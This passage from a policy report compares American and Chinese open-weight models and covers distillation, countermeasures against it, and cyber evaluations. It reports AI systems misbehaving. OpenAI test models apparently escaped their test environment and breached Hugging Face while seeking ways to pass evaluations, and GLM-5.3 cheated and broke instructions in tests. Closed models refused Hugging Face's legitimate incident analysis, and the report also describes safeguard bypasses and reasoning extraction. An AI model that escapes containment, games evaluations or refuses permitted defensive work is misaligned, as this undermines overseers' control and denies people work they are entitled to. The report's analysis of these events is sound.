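| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
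| Beam | Reflection, US | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 75.2 | 76.4 | 70.2 |

Amazon ran the coding tests and most of the science tests itself, but the results for professional work come from an independent leaderboard. Its full comparison has nine public tests and three private Amazon tests. K3.1 Pro was the best open model on eight of the public tests, and Ergo was the best on all three private ones. Amazon says it kept the data for the private tests out of training, which makes them harder to game, but they use tasks from its own businesses and may suit its own model. K3.1 Pro looks stronger overall, which agrees with Raschka's ranking.

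One of the House chairmen's findings was that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative, but Ergo provided one within two weeks. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on all three tests in the table. On Amazon's private coding test, it cost about 10% less per task than K3.1 Pro and finished sooner.

Before Ergo, the American models were much weaker. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, but by the developers' own scores, neither it nor Reflection's Beam matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size, so customers could pay less per task even if the price per token was no lower. Beam's intended rival, GLM-5.2, was already several months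 old and had been overtaken by K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

Smaller American models include the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large models, which the startup Arcee AI began releasing in January 2026, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma models can run on a single machine, which suits customers who value privacy or low costs more than the best performance. They also pose little threat to the closed models that both companies make money from.

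Nvidia's Nemotron, which comes with its training data, is the most open of the large American models. It scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, against K3.1 Pro's 89.0, so its scores near zero in the table do not mean that it is useless. A developer who needs an agent for long coding tasks would get far more from Kimi or Ergo, though outsiders can learn less about how those models were made.

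### Whether limits would weaken or help American developers

American developers lost the lead in open models even though no US law prohibited publishing weights, so the absence of restrictions does not guarantee American leadership. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, closer than K3 would be two years later. That December the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models, in capability, according to SemiAnalysis. Chinese companies then took the top places in the open rankings.

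The signatories' argument is stronger when applied to a limit on all capable open models. Such a rule could have blocked the release of Ergo, which brought American open models within three months of Chinese ones, but it would not have removed K3.1 Pro from servers in Europe or Asia. Customers there who insist on open weights would have had fewer American options, as the signatories fear.

A limit on Chinese models alone would probably move some American demand to American models. The companies' evidence suggests that many could switch quickly, and since December they have had a capable American open model to switch to. In July, the same limit would have forced them to use a much weaker open model or pay for a closed one. Even now, some would choose a closed model and others might choose an open one from France, so American open-weight developers would gain only part of the demand that Chinese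 models lost.

A limit at home also would not win customers abroad. A company in Indonesia could still choose between K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and American companies would have to compete with foreign rivals that could use the better model. A limit could help indirectly if extra sales at home paid for a better American model that foreigners wanted. That would take time, and nobody has measured how large the extra sales would be.

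Demand for American open models also exists without a ban. Amazon said it built Ergo after customers asked for an open-weight model from a US provider, Mzekandaba reports. Worries about Chinese models may have contributed to those requests. If so, American developers have already gained some of the business a ban is supposed to give them.

Chinese state media have published a warning similar to the signatories'. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Global Times, quotes experts who expect that American efforts to discourage Chinese models will damage US innovation, competitiveness and global trust. China would benefit if Washington believed this, so the article adds little independent support for the signatories' warning.

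### Public money for American open models

Two of the letter's requests, for computing power and shared training assets, would help American developers without restricting anyone. The federal government had already accepted both aims. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers and educators computing time, data and models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for encouraging open models and improving access to computing for startups and academics.

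Public funding for open models has been small. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million over five years to the institute AI2 to build fully open models for science. Nvidia alone plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over a similar period, about 170 times as much. Public programmes the size of the AI2 grant can support research and small models, but they cannot pay for a series of models to rival Kimi.

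Official support for open models has been uneven since the letter. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security and left open-weight AI off it (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Promotion may help good models win customers, but developers would still need chips to train them.

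In November, the House chairmen urged the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their models, which the chairmen thought would increase private companies' confidence in the models. Their request for computing power is much like the signatories', but it is more closely tied to open weights because it would reserve the computing power for companies that develop open-weight models. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

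Government purchases could do more for such companies than a grant of computing time, because a large, dependable customer would help cover the cost of training. But agencies could download the model and pay only for hosting, as Airbnb does with Qwen. The purchases would then support hosts more than developers, unless the contracts also paid for training or customisation.

A public American dataset would give Chinese laboratories free training data similar to what they reportedly buy from American data-labelling companies. Forbes puts those sales at about $500 million a year, a figure the chairmen repeat without confirming. The government could restrict the dataset to approved users, but American startups would then need permission to use it, and developers could not publish the data alongside their models the way Nvidia does with Nemotron.

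## Distillation: ordinary technique or theft

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

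### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer wants a student that is good at fixing software. The developer writes or collects prompts on that subject, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, discarding any whose code does not run. The developer then trains the student to produce the saved answers, tests it on new problems and adds more prompts of the kinds it fails.

The student can learn from more than the text of the answers. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), originally for image and speech recognition. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives option *i* the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

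*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher one evens them out, so that unlikely options count for more in training. The student's own scores give its probabilities *q*ᵢ in the same way. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = *T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The sum is zero when the student and teacher agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The factor *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

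Take the prompt "She poured the tea into a", and suppose that only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| mug | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| shoe | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

An untrained student assigns each word a probability of 33.3%. At *T* = 1, *L* is 0.66. The first training step raises the student's score for "cup" and lowers the other two. It lowers "shoe" about one and a half times as much as "mug", because the student's probability for "shoe" is 31.7 percentage points too high and its probability for "mug" is 21.6 points too high.

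Closed services mainly sell text, so a competitor usually sees only the word the teacher chose. The developer then trains the student to make the teacher's whole answer more likely, by reducing

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is the answer's token number *t*. If the teacher wrote "cup", this step lowers "mug" and "shoe" equally, as if a mug were no better than a shoe for holding tea. The student would learn the difference only from many answers to similar prompts, in which "mug" turned up about seven times as often as "shoe". Text therefore carries the same information less efficiently. A model with published weights is a more convenient teacher, because anyone who runs it can read all of its probabilities.

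### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested their method on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on 10,000 test images when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when also trained to match a larger network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the small network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

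Distillation also works well for reasoning in language models. In its 2025 report on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on R1's outputs, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone.

The most valuable material for a student model is its teacher's reasoning, the working that the teacher writes before its final answer. Xu (许), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an Anthropic experiment with students of Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries of the reasoning. In a test on coding and defensive security, OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, according to O’Shei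 (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

A student model can also learn its teacher's style without gaining its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students had gained little on tasks that their training data did not cover. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that foreign developers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He was also concerned, ASIS International reports, that distilled models could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Amodei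 wrote in his Anthropic statement that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. The digit experiment makes this plausible, but Anthropic gives no scores for the effect. The company also warns that its safeguards do not transfer. A student could learn to refuse harmful requests by imitating refusals, but its developer can leave refusals out of the training data. Filters that run alongside the teacher are separate software, so a student cannot acquire them from the teacher's answers.

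Distillation is different from copying weights. Someone who steals weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody has tested. A distiller needs a capable base model and the computing power to train it, and ends up with a different model. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI says the operators of one campaign got its models to reveal protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or compromising a database.

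### What the two sides disagree about

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. It accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using large numbers of proxy accounts and bypassing safeguards to extract capabilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that it committed the administration to tell American companies about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

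O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls prompted by American unease about Chinese open models.

The memorandum, Kratsios's July statement and the letter all allow for ordinary distillation. Amodei also accepts the letter's proposal to deal with other distillation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The remaining dispute is over how much conduct counts as unlawful, and whether the response should extend beyond the offender to the model and its users.

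An American startup might pay for a closed model under its own name and train a competing product on the model's answers. It would not be hiding its identity, but it would probably be breaking the supplier's terms. Axios interprets the administration's idea of theft as covering industrial-scale distillation through fake accounts, evasive access or violations of terms. If violating the terms is enough, AI companies can define theft through their own contracts. The letter leaves such a startup's position unclear.

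### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those totals.

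| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, but established only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these for training.

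Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Still, it gives specific dates and numbers of accounts, and it attributed the February campaigns using network data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Together, these reports are good evidence that large-scale extraction took place, but they do not show how much it improved any particular model, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the core question. Just Security, which favours sanctions, also concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one developer. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to investigate this.

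### The case against Kimi K3

On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and of building an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. He also accused it of gaining access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers containing the chips and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

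Researchers quickly pointed out that there was no public evidence for the distillation claim, Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

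The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot's head of enterprise business responded to rumours about distillation. He told reporters that K3's performance came from original architecture and that the model was not a distilled replica of existing ones, according to the Moonshot AI interview. This does not rule out distillation, because a model with an original architecture can still be trained on Claude's answers. After the post, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

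Xia leaves out Fable's first release on 9 June. Willison (2026) quoted its safeguards on 10 June, and it was on sale for three days before the government's order. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting Fable's answers more than five weeks before it introduced K3. That is still very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. If Moonshot used Fable, it most likely did so in the last stage of training, when a modest amount of good data can make a large difference.

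In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, stating that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". The agencies describe no evidence in their account of Moonshot, though they may have classified evidence.

Some details of the advisory also look unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. It is an open-weight model, so distilling it need not have involved any deception.

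Anthropic knows more than any other company about who used Fable, yet its September report does not claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable. The report describes the campaigns as targeting Anthropic's Opus models and says Moonshot used Claude's reasoning to train "its models", without naming K3. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable in particular.

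Distillation is also unlikely to explain most of K3's ability. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 115 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 20 trillion tokens that Moonshot's enterprise head used as an example when describing the efficiency of the company's training method. Even OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

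The chip accusation is harder to assess. Kratsios said only that Moonshot "likely" trained K3 on the chips in Thailand. The Commerce Department was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies over their use of such chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Responding mainly to the proposed restrictions, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models and called the models excellent. These remarks don't address where Moonshot got its chips.

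### Countermeasures and their costs

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this in reasoning tokens, according to a quote in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, improved the software that detects and blocks attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

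OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of training, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are large improvements, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would not include better-hidden campaigns. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop distillation. The student models trained on summaries still scored 71.8%, although without their scores before training, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from Claude.

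Distillers can also switch to a different model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected. Companies could respond faster by sharing information about fraudulent accounts, but Just Security explains that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages them. Its author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Such guidance would be a targeted measure of the kind the letter requests, and would not restrict anyone's use of open models.

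Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. Xu reports that some developers had to update their software, and that Anthropic now charges for requests its safeguards block, though it puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Anthropic has also lost money by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens, and such losses give other suppliers a reason to do nothing about distillation.

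### Where a legal line could run

Fortune (2026) framed the February dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. US law offers several possible answers.

| Legal basis | What it could cover | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Using a service to build a competing model when its terms forbid this | Binds only those who accepted the terms |
| Fraud | False identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys | Does not reach customers who pay under their own names |
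| Trade secrets | Protected reasoning obtained by deception | Does not cover answers sold openly to customers |
| Copyright | Copying protected text | Text written entirely by a machine has no human author |

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. A breach lets Anthropic close the account and sue for damages, but a developer that bought saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Anthropic reports that SenseTime obtained some of its training data this way.

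The line between ordinary technique and theft is clearest when fraud is involved. Using a stolen card to pay for access to a model is illegal whatever the buyer later does with the model's answers, so a court would not have to decide whether distillation itself is wrong. But offenders are hard to find. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

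Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but it expressly permits reverse engineering. A model's ordinary answers fit this definition poorly because the company sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning fits it better, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's new protections may strengthen their legal position as well as their technical defenses.

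Copyright is the weakest basis for calling distillation theft. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that US copyright requires a human author, and AI companies' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

None of this clearly settles how to treat an American company that downloads a model after its developer has distilled Claude illegally. Harvey built its legal model on K3 and had no part in how Moonshot trained it. Moonshot has published the weights, so punishing Moonshot would not remove whatever K3 learned from Claude. Action against K3's users would affect many companies that did nothing wrong, and it would be very hard to prove which of the model's abilities came from Claude.

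### The charge of hypocrisy

Some critics find Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work and presume this is fair use, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports. Others suspect Anthropic wants tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. O'Brien adds that borrowing "can go both ways", since Cursor built its coding model on Kimi. That comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi for others to build on.

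Anthropic could reply that its complaint is about fake accounts and stolen cards, which are wrong whatever its own record. But Anthropic has also faced legal trouble over how it obtained data. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that it was fair use for the company to train on books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

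By the same standard, developers that extracted Claude's reasoning through fraudulent accounts did wrong, but the standard doesn't support calling all unauthorised distillation theft. If authors can't stop a company from training on a book it bought, an AI developer has a weak claim of theft against an honest customer who trains a model on answers they paid for, although the developer can still sue for breach of contract.

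## Cybersecurity: whether wide access helps defenders or attackers

Nvidia and the letter's other signatories argue that open weights let defenders match the AI that attackers already use and let many separate teams find and fix flaws. Three days after the letter, 37 companies, including some of its signatories, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with a similar aim, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

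Amodei replied for Anthropic that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where making a weapon could take far less time than developing a vaccine. Software favours defenders more than biology does, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days.

Attackers and defenders also need somewhat different abilities. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability (a weakness in software) from developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). An attacker needs an exploit, but a defender can often repair a flaw without building one. A model that is good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them should therefore help defenders more than attackers.

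The effect of wide access also depends on who the attackers are. Security experts warn that low-level criminals, who used to lack the skill or money for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*. A government with its own trained hackers gains less from a free model. The signatories' premise that attackers already have advanced AI is more plausible for such governments than for low-level criminals.

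### What testers found in July

The day before the letter came out, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. They used two main tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.
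- The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

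GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu, had been the most capable open model for this work. K3 was clearly better, but still far behind the leading closed models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

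That conclusion is rightly cautious because the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The test also produced only one success in ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

In another respect, the table understates how useful K3 was to attackers compared with the public versions of the American models. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

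Later that month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier when tested on 70 short tasks. On longer network attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. In a separate assessment, CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

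Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but $85 would pay for 71 attempts with it. Low prices help attackers who can try many targets and need only one success, as well as small companies that want to check their own software but cannot afford a closed model.

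AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match a jump that closed models had made in April. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks.

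### How GLM-5.3 changed the picture

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, introduced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. On these tests, an open model had caught up with leading closed models at finding flaws but not yet at exploiting them.

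GLM-5.3 was not far behind at exploitation either. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete exploits without human help and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. On 17 September, CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

Other testers found a similar improvement. In July, the security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never finished any of the company's multi-stage scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an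 open model but still behind leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly violated instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This may not matter much to an attacker, but a company that lets the model examine its live systems would have to supervise it closely.

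In the November report on the House Homeland Security Committee's site, the two chairmen describe GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which was only five months older. They conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and it may slightly overstate GLM-5.3's ability. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the Chinese model only as approaching Mythos Preview. If so, an open model would take longer than five months to fully match Mythos Preview.

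The closed models' April jump in ability reached open models about five months later, within the lag of four to seven months that AISI had measured in July. But the models anyone could download were now more capable. In July, K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and by September an open model could build complete exploits.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run privately than K3. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter, the company's Greg Brockman publicly warned about open models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to the same article.

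### How long systems stay exposed

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A simple model can illustrate how much this time is worth. Suppose that defenders can use a new capability *L* months before it is openly available, and that they need *P* months to repair the flaws they find with it. If attackers get the capability only when it becomes openly available, systems remain exposed for

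*E* = *P* − *L*

months whenever *P* is greater than *L*. Otherwise the defenders finish in time and *E* is zero.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. If GLM-5.3 gave everyone a similar ability five months later, *L* was five months in this case. A flaw that took three months to repair would have been fixed two months before that ability became widely available, while one that took eight months would have been exposed for three.

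The table compares several values of *L*. The repair times are invented because *P* varies widely in practice. It can range from one night for a browser that updates itself to years for a hospital running old software.

| Defenders' head start | *L* in months | Exposure if *P* = 3 | Exposure if *P* = 6 | Exposure if *P* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag of open models in 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
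| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Zhipu's early access for security partners | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| No early access | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The third row reflects Zhipu's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. For a partner without access to a comparable closed model, two weeks would allow time for an urgent repair but little else.

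The five-month figure is also slightly too high, because it runs to the date of Anthropic's report, and the weights came out earlier, around the end of August. The real head start was between four and five months, and only the organisations Anthropic had chosen had it. Others could install the repairs those organisations produced but could not search their own software with Mythos Preview, so the last row applies to them for flaws in that software.

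The signatories' point about many teams finding and repairing flaws needs qualifying, because usually only a program's maintainers can issue a repair for everyone. If defenders find 60 flaws in a program and its maintainers can repair ten a month, ten flaws will still be open when the weights are released five months later. If more teams search and find 120 flaws, the maintainers will still repair only 50 in that time, leaving 70 open. The extra searching does no harm, since the flaws were already there, but it helps only as fast as the maintainers can repair what is found.

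Government can shorten *P* without restricting any model. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate using AI to find flaws and fixing them. CyberScoop reports that supporting the people who maintain open-source AI tools is a large part of it.

The model's weakest assumption is that attackers lack the capability until open weights are published. The signatories believe attackers already have advanced AI, and if that is true, the effect of publication can reverse. Suppose attackers obtain the capability in month two, and a company with no access to a closed model needs six months for repairs. If the weights are published in month five, the company can start then and is safe in month 11. If they are published in month nine, it is exposed until month 15, four months longer.

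If attackers do not have the capability, publication gives it to them, and the same company is then exposed from month five until month 11. Delaying publication would only postpone those six months, unless the company could use the delay to start its repairs with a closed model. The signatories' case is therefore strongest where attackers already have good tools and honest companies cannot get them. Developers of closed models could weaken that case considerably by giving more defenders early access.

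### Hugging Face's investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to SC Media's summary of the company's own report, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system based on a language model, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first used leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the analysis because the material was full of attack commands. The company completed the investigation with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It complained that the closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026).

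On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that closed models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's evaluations. The incident is good evidence for the signatories' warning that closed models can also fail dangerously, and for the claim in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure.

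GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, though less than some reports imply. Fortune and the Bulletin credit it with helping to detect the attack. SC Media reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after detecting the intrusion, and that the model helped the company understand what had happened.

Hugging Face used an open model because it needed one that would do the work, even though more capable closed models existed. OpenAI and Anthropic both let registered organisations use their most capable models for security, so quick registration for companies under attack might have solved the problem of refusals without open weights. But GLM-5.2 also let Hugging Face keep the exposed credentials and the record of the attack on its own machines, which registration would not have done. Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome, as it hosts open models and signed the letter, but its account of the refusals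 is specific and plausible.

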